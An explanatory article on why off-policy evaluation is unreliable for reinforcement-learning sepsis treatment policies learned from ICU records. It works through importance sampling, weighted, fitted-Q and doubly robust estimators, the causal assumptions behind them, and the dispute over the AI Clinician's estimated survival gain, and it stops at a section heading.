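# Why off-policy evaluation is unreliable for treatment policies learned from health records

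## How a treatment policy is valued from the records of other treatment

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses data produced under one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. Medical researchers use it when they have derived a new treatment rule from hospital records and want to know whether patients would fare better under it. The records cover only patients treated as their clinicians saw fit, so any estimate for the new rule must be inferred from those patients. In intensive care, such estimates have often been noisy, biased or disputed.

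The new rules usually come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a sequence of decisions from rewards instead of examples labelled with the right answer. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found it attractive for medicine because it suits treatments whose effects arrive late and does not require a mathematical model of the body in advance.

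### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Much of this work concerns sepsis, an infection that has led to organ dysfunction. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change during an intensive-care stay. Of these, 31 used reinforcement learning, and the largest group among the 31, ten studies, dealt with intravenous fluids and vasopressors.

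Clinicians give fluid and vasopressors to keep blood flowing to the organs. Fluid fills the circulation, and vasopressors raise blood pressure, chiefly by narrowing the blood vessels. According to the review *Sepsis*, current guidelines suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within the first three hours for patients whose circulation is failing. They name norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and set the initial target for mean arterial pressure at about 65 mmHg. (For patients aged 65 and over, the 2026 guidelines suggest 60 to 65, according to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*.) Clinicians have much less guidance after those first hours. Two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluid strategies and the alternatives, and *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* describes the best time to start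 norepinephrine as still under investigation. Too much fluid can also collect in the tissues and damage organs. Clinicians therefore have room to treat similar patients differently, and off-policy evaluation depends on their having done so.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned sepsis care into a formal decision problem. They took 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The patient's *state* at each step is a summary of their record, which the researchers made by compressing 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the dose of fluid and the dose of vasopressor for that step. Each treatment has five levels (none, plus the four quartiles of the doses that clinicians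 gave), which makes 25 combinations. The *reward* is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if they died. A patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, which averaged 13 steps in these data.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, a treatment or a probability for each treatment. The *behaviour policy* consists of the probabilities that clinicians in fact followed. Nobody wrote these down, so researchers have to estimate them from the records. The *target policy* is the learned one, whose worth is in question. Its *value* is the average total reward that patients would obtain under it:

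V = average over patients of [ r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number at or slightly below 1. The lower γ is, the less later rewards count. Gottesman and colleagues set the final reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ at 0.95. In their cohort 21% of patients died, so the average final reward was 58. Thirteen steps of discounting roughly halve that, which gives the clinicians' treatment a value of about 30.

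If clinicians could follow the target policy for a few thousand patients, they could estimate its value by averaging those patients' outcomes. Reinforcement learning in games works in roughly this way, with the algorithm trying actions, some of them at random, and learning from the failures. On a ward, that would mean giving random doses of vasopressor to people in shock. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) calls it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) says that most reinforcement learning in healthcare works from fixed records because such exploration is dangerous. A randomised trial would be a better test, but a hospital needs some reason to think a policy is safe before it enrols anyone, and OPE is supposed to provide that reason.

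### Weighting the patients whose treatment matched

In a simple example with one decision per patient, clinicians treated 10 of 100 patients, and 8 of those 10 survived. The target policy treats everyone. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, so its value is the share of the 100 who would have survived if all had been treated. Suppose for now that the patients looked alike when the clinicians decided, so that each had a 0.1 chance of treatment.

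*Importance sampling* uses the treated patients to represent the whole cohort. A patient's *importance weight* is the probability of their treatment under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for a treated patient and 0 ÷ 0.9 = 0 for an untreated one. The estimate is the weighted sum of outcomes divided by the number of patients. Eight of the ten treated patients survived, so the estimate is (8 × 10) ÷ 100 = 0.8. If one more of the ten had died, it would have been 0.7, a change of ten percentage points from a single death in a cohort of 100.

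With several decisions the ratios multiply. Write e for the target policy and b for the behaviour policy, and let s(t) and a(t) be the patient's state and treatment at step t. Then:

ρ(t) = e( a(t) | s(t) ) ÷ b( a(t) | s(t) )

W(t) = ρ(1) × ρ(2) × … × ρ(t)

Importance sampling estimate = average over patients of [ W × G ]

W without a step number is the weight over the whole trajectory, and G is the patient's total discounted reward.

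An estimator can miss a policy's true value because of *variance*, the scatter of its estimates from one sample of patients to another, or *bias*, the difference between the average of its estimates over many samples and the true value. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) combines the two in a standard measure, the mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator with a little bias can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one with high variance.

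Importance sampling is unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are right and clinicians sometimes gave each treatment that the target policy would give. Its weakness is high variance. Jiang and Li (2015) observe in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. If clinicians choose the target policy's dose half the time at each step, a patient whose doses match the policy for 13 steps has a weight of 8,192, and nearly all other patients have a weight of zero.

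One remedy uses the fact that a later treatment cannot change an earlier reward. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

Per-decision estimate = average over patients of [ W(1)·r(1) + γ·W(2)·r(2) + γ²·W(3)·r(3) + … ]

This estimate is correct under the same conditions and usually varies less. It helps little with sepsis, though, because when the only reward comes at the end of the stay, every term but the last is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

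*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

WIS estimate = sum of [ W × G ] ÷ sum of W

In the example the weights add up to 100, so the result is again 0.8. The two methods differ when the weights add up to something else. Suppose a lottery gave each of the 100 patients a 0.1 chance of treatment and, by luck, 13 received it and 11 of them survived. Ordinary importance sampling gives 110 ÷ 100 = 1.1, a survival rate above 100%. WIS gives 110 ÷ 130, or about 0.85, and its estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes.

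Rescaling the weights introduces some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. If only one patient has a non-zero weight, the rescaled weight is 1 whatever the target policy is, so the estimate is that patient's outcome under the clinicians' care. Thomas and Brunskill noted, of a related estimator, that the expected result starts at the value of the behaviour policy and moves towards that of the target policy as trajectories accumulate. With a small sample, the estimated value of a new policy therefore tends to be closer to that of current practice than its true value is. WIS also has a per-decision form, which rescales the weights separately at each step. Jiang and Li report that practitioners regard it as the most practical of the importance sampling estimators.

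How many patients does such an estimate really rest on? The usual measure is the *effective sample size* (ESS):

ESS = (sum of W)² ÷ sum of W²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients, all treated under the target policy, who would give the same precision. In the example it is 100² ÷ (10 × 10²) = 10. With ten patients, a survival rate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the data fit a true rate of 0.6 nearly as well as one of 0.9. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) showed that the formula depends on several approximations, so it is a rule of thumb.

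Some papers, including that of Gottesman and colleagues, use the same name for the number of patients with a non-zero weight. In the example that number is also 10, but only because the weights are equal. Suppose instead that 18 of the 100 patients were very sick, and that clinicians treated 9 of them and only one of the 82 milder cases. Each of the nine now has a weight of 2, and the one mild case has a weight of 82. The number of non-zero weights is still 10, which doesn't reflect how much the estimate depends on the mild case. The ESS is 10,000 ÷ 6,760, about 1.5. If 8 of the ten survive, the estimate is 0.96 if the mild case is among the survivors and 0.16 if not.

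### Predicting outcomes instead

The other main approach uses the records to learn what follows from each treatment, then computes what the target policy would lead to, without using importance weights. The central quantity is Q(s, a), the expected total reward from then on if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the target policy chooses all later treatments.

*Model-based evaluation* starts from a model of how patients change. From the records, researchers estimate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a is next in state s′, and R(s, a), the average immediate reward. They set the value after the last step to zero and work backwards:

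Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of [ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) = sum over a of [ e(a | s) × Q(s, a) ]

The estimate is the average of V over the states in which patients arrived. Simulating many patients in the model and averaging their rewards gives the same answer.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced, does without the model of the patient and estimates Q by repeated regression:

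1. Start with some initial Q, for instance zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded step, compute a target y = r + γ × sum over a′ of [ e(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′) ], where s′ is the state that actually came next. After the last step of a stay there is no s′, and y is just r.
3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a. This regression is the new Q.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until Q stops changing.

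The estimate is then the average of Q over patients' first states, using the treatments that the target policy would give. In the sepsis problem, the first round captures only the link between the final four hours and survival. Each further round carries that information back one step, so a stay of 13 steps takes 13 rounds. From the second round on, the regression trains partly on the previous round's predictions, so an error in an early round can also carry back to earlier steps.

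Both methods give correct values if the state contains everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next, and if the fitted functions are accurate for the treatments that the target policy chooses. Jiang and Li note that such estimates have low variance and negligible bias when the state is represented exactly and every pair of state and treatment appears often enough in the data. In real problems many pairs never appear, so the regression has to generalise from pairs that do, and the resulting bias is, in their words, "in general hard to quantify from data".

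With only one decision, model-based evaluation and FQE both reduce to a single regression of survival on treatment. If that regression averages the outcomes of the ten treated patients, it gives 0.8, as the other methods do. But suppose researchers fitted it to an earlier set of records, and it predicts a survival probability of 0.9 for any treated patient. The estimated value is then 0.9, however many of the ten die. This estimate is stable, but it is too high if treated patients now survive at a rate of 0.8.

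### Correcting the prediction

The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator begins with the regression and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For one decision Jiang and Li write it in this form, with Q̂ and V̂ standing for the regression's predictions:

DR estimate = average over patients of [ V̂(s) + ρ × ( r − Q̂(s, a) ) ]

In the example, V̂ is 0.9 for all 100 patients. The outcomes of the eight treated survivors were each 0.1 above the prediction, and those of the two treated patients who died were each 0.9 below it, so the errors add up to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. Multiplying by the weight of 10 and dividing by 100 patients gives a correction of −0.1, which lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.8. The whole correction comes from the same ten patients as before, because the other 90 have a weight of zero and contribute only their predicted outcomes.

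The table gives each method's result for three versions of the records. The chance of treatment is 0.1 throughout, and the regression, fitted to other data, always predicts 0.9.

| Estimator | 10 treated, 8 survive | 10 treated, 7 survive | 13 treated, 11 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| WIS | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Regression alone (model-based or FQE) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
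| DR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Weighted DR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In the last column, DR does much better than plain importance sampling because the weights multiply the prediction errors, which are mostly small, rather than the outcomes. In the middle column, DR is no steadier than plain importance sampling.

For a sequence of decisions the correction applies at each step:

DR estimate = average over patients of [ V̂(s(1)) + sum over t of γᵗ⁻¹ × W(t) × ( r(t) + γ·V̂(s(t+1)) − Q̂(s(t), a(t)) ) ]

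The bracket after W(t) is the regression's error at that step. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted form, WDR, rescales the weights at each step so that they sum to one across patients, as WIS does. This introduces a small bias but usually reduces variance considerably.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the regression or the behaviour probabilities are right. This is an advantage, but the guarantee is for large samples, and the weights are still products over many steps. Jiang and Li show that even a perfect Q̂ leaves the estimator with a large variance when patients' courses are themselves unpredictable, as they are in sepsis. The records used for the correction must also be separate from those used to learn the policy and fit the regression, or the estimate is no longer unbiased. Researchers therefore split their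 patients into groups, which leaves fewer for the evaluation. If both the regression and the behaviour probabilities are somewhat wrong, as is normal with hospital data, the guarantee does not apply.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight artificial environments, including a driving game and several small grids and graphs. They knew the target policy's true value because they could run it 10,000 times in each environment. No estimator won consistently. The most successful, a hybrid that blends weighted doubly robust estimates with FQE, came within 10% of the best performer under the same conditions 30% of the time, compared with 23.7% for FQE alone and 4.7% for the best importance sampling method. Long sequences hurt every method, especially those that use importance weights. A large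 gap between the target and behaviour policies also hurt every method, though it hurt regression less when there was little data. When the behaviour policy was poorly estimated, the weighted and doubly robust methods did worse than simple regression. Sepsis records combine long sequences with an unknown behaviour policy, and a hospital has no true value to check the estimate against. The comparison is only a weak reason to prefer regression-based methods for these records, because none of the environments resembled a patient.

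### What must hold at the bedside

So far, we have used the ten treated patients' survival to estimate what treatment would do for the other 90. That inference is causal, and no formula above justifies it. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) moves from observed data to a causal estimate one assumption at a time, and we can do the same here. We want to know how many of the 100 patients would survive if all received treatment. *Consistency* lets us use the observed survival, 8 out of 10, for the patients who were treated. The absence of unmeasured *confounding* lets us apply the same rate to the 90 who were not. *Support* means that the treated group included patients of every relevant kind, from whom we can estimate a survival rate.

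Consistency means that a treated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that treatment produces. It fails when the recorded treatment differs from the one the policy would order. In the sepsis problem, an action is a range of doses over four hours. A steady infusion and a short burst can fall into the same range, and the top quartile has no upper limit. If the policy recommends "the highest level of vasopressor", it is unclear which dose in that group a clinician should give. The chart can also misstate the treatment a patient received. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) says consistency requires accurate recording of treatment, and Zhao points out that a record may show an order and not its delivery. Labrecque treats the absence of measurement error as a separate, fourth assumption and illustrates the effect of such error with a hypothetical programme that lowers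 newborn mortality by 0.3 per 1,000. With 50 hospitals in each group, ten wrong entries per group reduce the apparent benefit to 0.18 per 1,000. Smit and colleagues consider consistency often plausible for intensive-care treatments and worry more about the other two assumptions.

Support requires that clinicians gave a treatment to patients in a given state often enough for us to estimate its effect on them. At a minimum, Thomas and Brunskill state, the target policy must give a treatment zero probability wherever the behaviour policy does. Good care makes support harder to achieve, because clinicians do not experiment with patients whose needs are clear. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, a 2026 study of when patients should leave intensive care, found too little variety in the data to evaluate every strategy, because staff usually keep the very sick and discharge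 the very healthy.

Estimators handle missing support differently, and none of their estimates shows that it is missing. Suppose that clinicians had treated none of the 82 milder patients, and that 7 of the 9 very sick patients whom they treated survived. Importance sampling gives 14 ÷ 100 = 0.14, as if all 82 had died. WIS gives 0.78, which is the survival rate for the very sick, as the estimate for all patients. A regression extrapolates to the milder patients, so its estimate for them depends on the form of the model. Labrecque describes the same problem with an ordinary adjusted regression, which returns the effect found in the one group of hospitals that used the programme as though it applied to all hospitals. Support can at least be checked, though Smit and colleagues warn that checking it is complex when treatment changes over time, and they expect violations in intensive care.

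Confounding arises when something influenced both the treatment and the outcome and the analysis does not properly adjust for it. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so a comparison that ignores severity makes treatment look harmful. If severity is in the record, the estimators can adjust for it, as the weights of 2 and 82 did above. Confounding remains a problem when the clinician responded to something missing from the record, such as the look of a patient's skin or a family's wish to limit care. It can also arise when researchers reduce 47 features to a simpler state and lose a fact that was in the chart.

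Over a series of decisions, this condition has to hold at every step. Adjusting for confounding also becomes harder. Blood pressure at noon, for example, influences the noon dose but is also partly a result of the morning dose. An ordinary regression that adjusts for noon pressure therefore removes some of the morning dose's effect along with the confounding. Methods that proceed step by step, as the OPE estimators do, can avoid this if the record is complete. Smit and colleagues compared effect estimates from sixteen studies with and without proper adjustment for such variables, and in three the effect changed direction.

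*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the absence of unmeasured confounding as the condition that justifies learning from another policy's data at all. No test can establish this condition, as *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) acknowledges, so researchers have to argue for it from knowledge of the disease and of how clinicians decide. A better estimator does not help either. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) sorts existing methods into regression, importance sampling and combinations of the two, and concludes that none of the methods it lists can handle unmeasured confounding.

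Suppose that the clinicians in the 100-patient example treated the ten patients they judged most likely to recover, based on signs that nobody wrote down, and that only half of the other 90 would have survived with treatment. The true value of treating everyone is then (8 + 45) ÷ 100 = 0.53. Importance sampling, WIS and both doubly robust forms still give 0.8, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Zhao advises treating such agreement as a diagnostic and keeping the shared assumptions in mind. Only seven of the 79 studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed mentioned all three assumptions, and the studies that used reinforcement learning tended to omit them more often than the rest.

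## The AI Clinician and the dispute over its estimated survival gain

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, calls it the most prominent example of its kind. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They concluded from off-policy evaluation that the value of its treatments was on average "reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' treatments.

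### How the system was built and valued

The team built the policy from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, taken from eRI, a database owned by the medical device company Philips. The set-up resembles the one Gottesman and colleagues used, with four-hour steps, 25 dose combinations and a final reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. In MIMIC-III, survival meant being alive after 90 days. The eRI records stop at discharge, so survival there meant leaving hospital alive. The discount factor was 0.99.

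The policy itself came from a model of how patients change:

1. The researchers grouped the four-hour records by their similarity across 48 variables, which gave 750 patient states.
2. For each state and treatment, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, died or went home, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could not recommend treatments clinicians hardly ever gave.
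3. They ran *policy iteration* on this model. The procedure starts with a random policy, computes the value of every treatment in every state, switches each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats until nothing changes.

Komorowski and colleagues could also have used the model to estimate the policy's value, but they were wary of the bias in such estimates. They instead used WIS on patients they had kept out of the training data. Because the AI Clinician recommends one treatment per state, a patient who received a different dose even once would have had a weight of zero. The researchers therefore "softened" the policy, so that it gives the recommended treatment with probability 0.99 and some other treatment with probability 0.01. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if the other 24 treatments share the 0.01 evenly, one mismatched dose makes a patient's weight more than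 2,000 times smaller, all else being equal.

The researchers measured uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, drawing many new samples from the same patients, with replacement, and recomputing the estimate for each sample. In eRI, the median estimate was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, and half of the AI Clinician's bootstrap estimates lay between 84.3 and 87.7. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Under its policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records.

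The trade-press report *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* went further, stating that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Hospital records cannot show this because they contain no outcome for the dose a patient did not receive.

The estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe because it implies that almost no patients would have died, and Komorowski and colleagues themselves observed that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed. The implication follows from the death rate in eRI, where 16.4% of patients died in hospital and the average final reward was therefore 67.2. The clinicians' estimate of 56.9 is about 15% lower, which is roughly what discounting over a stay of up to 18 steps would produce. With the same discount, a policy under which every patient survived would score about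 85.

WIS can produce such a score only if nearly all the weight falls on survivors. One way this can happen is by chance, if a handful of patients carry most of the weight. At eRI's death rate, ten patients would all survive about one time in six. It can also happen if the patients whose treatment matched the policy were much healthier than the rest. The effective sample size would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not give it. (In a test on sepsis patients the same year, Gottesman and colleagues had only 25 usable patients.)

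### Keeping the best of 500 policies

The policy tested on eRI was one of 500 candidates. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the clustering 500 times on random selections of 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions, learned a policy from each, and estimated its value on the remaining 20%, about 3,400 admissions. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Riachi and colleagues describe this step as following guidelines from Gottesman and colleagues. Using the lower bound was meant as a precaution because it penalises policies with uncertain estimates, but selecting the highest of many noisy values still tends to yield one that is too high.

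Suppose all 500 policies are equally good, with a true value of 57, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 5. The highest estimate will be about three standard errors too high, at about 72. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.64 standard errors below that, at about 64, which is still seven points above the true value.

The table gives the average result for different numbers of equally good policies, in standard errors from the true value, assuming normally distributed errors.

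| Policies compared | Best estimate | Lower bound of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.64 |
| 10 | +1.54 | −0.11 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +0.86 |
| 500 | +3.04 | +1.39 |

A 95% bound holds 95% of the time only if the policy was chosen in advance. Komorowski and colleagues plotted the best lower bound as they added models, and reported that it consistently exceeded the clinicians' upper bound once they had built enough models. The table shows that the best lower bound can rise like this even if all the policies are equally good. Part of the rise may still have been real, because a larger collection of policies is more likely to include a good one.

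The true inflation was probably smaller than three standard errors, because the 500 policies came from overlapping groups of patients and the same 48 variables, so their estimates shared some of their errors. A shared error raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't change which one is highest. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average excess of the highest estimate falls from 3.04 to 3.04 × √(1 − r) standard errors, which is 1.52 when r = 0.75. The paper doesn't report this correlation, so the size of the inflation in MIMIC-III is unknown.

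The paper gives one indication of how much the clustering mattered. Komorowski and colleagues held a policy fixed and evaluated it against 500 versions of the behaviour policy, each from a different clustering. The AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these comparisons. They added that their selection procedure had, by design, discarded models in which the behaviour policy led to a low estimate.

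Testing on eRI addresses the part of the inflation that comes from chance, because the eRI patients were not used to choose the policy. A chance error in MIMIC-III should not recur in eRI. The eRI estimate was still close to the maximum, so choosing a policy that happened to look good in MIMIC-III cannot be the main explanation for it.

Testing on a second database does not remove systematic error, however. If WIS overvalues policies that match the care of the healthiest patients, choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours such policies. They will receive high estimates again in any database where clinicians treat healthy patients the same way.

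### The objections and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised many objections in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They first became suspicious because, in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models. The original team replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

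The most serious objection, from Jeter and colleagues, was that when patients die despite good care, their deaths count against the clinicians but drop out of the AI Clinician's importance sampling estimate whenever the system would have chosen a different treatment. In their view, the system could learn to act differently in hard cases and so keep those deaths out of its estimate.

The AI Clinician learned its treatments by policy iteration on the transition model. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) was used only afterwards, to estimate the value of the policies and choose among them. Patients whose treatment differs from the policy's drop out of the WIS estimate whether they survived or died. If the states captured everything relevant and the records included enough patients treated as the policy recommends, the remaining patients would correctly represent the missing ones.

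The objection does hold if the states are too coarse. Suppose one of the 750 states contains 80 mildly ill patients, of whom 76 survive, and 20 severely ill patients, of whom 10 survive. Clinicians can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, and they give vasopressors only to the severely ill. A policy of no vasopressors in this state matches the treatment of only the 80 mildly ill patients, so WIS estimates its survival rate at 76 ÷ 80, or 95%. The survival rate under the clinicians is 86%. The policy appears to save lives, although it would withhold the drug from the 20 patients who may need it most.

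Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, whichever of them was right. They saw no sign that their policy favoured the least sick. If it did, they argued, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This doesn't answer the objection, because a policy can recommend vasopressors for many patients who never received them and still get its estimated value from the patients for whom both it and the clinicians chose none. Settling the point would require knowing which patients had the most weight in the estimate.

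As evidence of support, the reply reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reassuring about single decisions, but few patients match a policy at every step of a long stay. Those who do are often healthier, stable patients who receive the same treatment, or none, for hours.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged, quoting their 2018 methods, that WIS and its bootstrap interval may both be biased, but they defended the method as arguably the state of the art. If the few patients with large weights all survived, resampling the same patients will rarely produce an estimate of high mortality, so a poor sample can itself make the interval narrow.

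Jeter and colleagues wanted evidence that the model's transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay lasted 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but much weaker evidence about the AI Clinician, which chose different doses, because a model can match the average death rate and still misestimate the effect of a dose.

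The AI Clinician averaged blood pressure over four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a clinician starts a vasopressor, so the average may look normal. Jeter and colleagues feared that the system would therefore learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

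Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, later compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients. The results depended on the learning method, but policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall when the researchers used one fixed estimate of the behaviour policy throughout. That supports the objection, but shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate, even though they describe the patient better. A 72-hour stay has 18 ratios to multiply at four-hour steps and 72 at one-hour steps, which makes the weights far more variable. Sun and Tang capped the weights to keep the comparison manageable, and their ranking relies on WIS.

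Jeter and colleagues also objected that the system was rewarded only for survival and so could not learn the link between vasopressors and blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues had a strong reply. Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and some treatments that improved short-term measurements had led to worse survival. A reward for normal blood pressure might have taught the policy to improve blood pressure readings at the expense of survival.

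Jeter and colleagues thought that the AI Clinician had been evaluated on the wrong patients, since about two-thirds of them never received a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues answered that deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions in medicine, so patients who did not get it belong in the data. This is reasonable, though it means that many of the matches come from patients who needed little treatment. The critics also calculated that 83.5% of patients in eRI, the second database, had sepsis. This was mistaken because it left out some 900,000 patients without signs of infection. Komorowski and colleagues put the rate at about 10.4%.

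Data quality is harder to judge. The researchers had excluded 331 of the 459 eRI units because their records of fluids or vasopressors were too sparse. Setting that rule in advance was sensible, but the test covers only hospitals with good records. The researchers also conceded in their reply that their plot of mortality against distance from the recommended dose let a litre too much cancel out a litre too little.

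Jeter and colleagues did not have the original code, so they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician from its published description. They used hourly time steps and records from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. Their best policy scored about 40, which they equated with a mortality of 30%. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the 65 mmHg target.

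Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single patient in a different model proves nothing about the AI Clinician. They added that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They were right that the exercise did not reproduce their result, but it does show that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give advice that a clinician would question. Komorowski's team put its code online in early 2019.

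### What has happened since

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Imperial College London's 2018 press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, had announced plans to try it in British hospitals and commercialise it. In XP1, the first of two studies that followed, the system ran in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty did not see its advice. An ethics committee approved that study in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*.

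The second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes it as a feasibility test ahead of a large randomised trial, with a planned enrolment of 64. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a June 2026 copy of the registry record, lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Neither study could have shown whether the system improves survival. A 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, lists the AI Clinician as not deployed.

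Some later work has examined the AI Clinician's recommendations without estimating their value. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, the developers worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous situations and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than human clinicians in three of them. This reduces the concern about plainly dangerous recommendations, at least in MIMIC-III, but provides little evidence about the ordinary decisions that make up most of a patient's care.

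In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used WIS to value a different sepsis system's recommendations for 6,928 patients. Overall, the system's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). In harder cases, where patients had abnormal results in many organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower. The interval for that group included zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant.

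The researchers then asked five sepsis experts to rate the possible treatments in six complex cases. Always following the system's single recommendation would have given the optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions, whereas doctors without its help chose optimally in 47.1%. Six cases is a small sample, and the team picked them for their difficulty. But the expert ratings do not depend on importance weights, and they agree in direction with the WIS result. Jeter and colleagues overstated the problem in saying that hard cases go ungraded, but they were right to distrust an average dominated by easier ones.

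In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), two members of the original team and their co-authors argue that current models cannot distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis at the natural end of life, and that earlier treatment decisions shape the outcomes in the records. To exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, the 2018 study left out those who died soon after their vasopressors stopped. That rule cannot identify every patient whose doctors had already decided to limit care, so confounding could remain.

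Newer estimators have not solved the shortage of matching patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used a doubly robust estimator and fitted Q-evaluation to compare several policies on 500 MIMIC-III patients. The two methods gave estimates of opposite sign for two of the policies. The effective sample size was low for every policy that differed from what clinicians had done.

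## A 2018 test of standard estimators on sepsis patients

The shortage of matching patients was already clear in 2018, the year the AI Clinician appeared. That year, Gottesman and colleagues ran several standard estimators on sepsis patients and judged all of them unreliable for the problem. Three of those colleagues, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also wrote the AI Clinician paper, and both projects used 750 patient states.

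The 2018 experiment predates fitted Q-evaluation and covers a single hospital. The later sections on seventeen thousand evaluations and on a stroke registry cover newer methods and larger cohorts. But researchers still use the estimators tested in 2018. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) evaluates intensive-care policies with WIS, its per-decision form and the doubly robust estimator.

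### Four policies and five estimators

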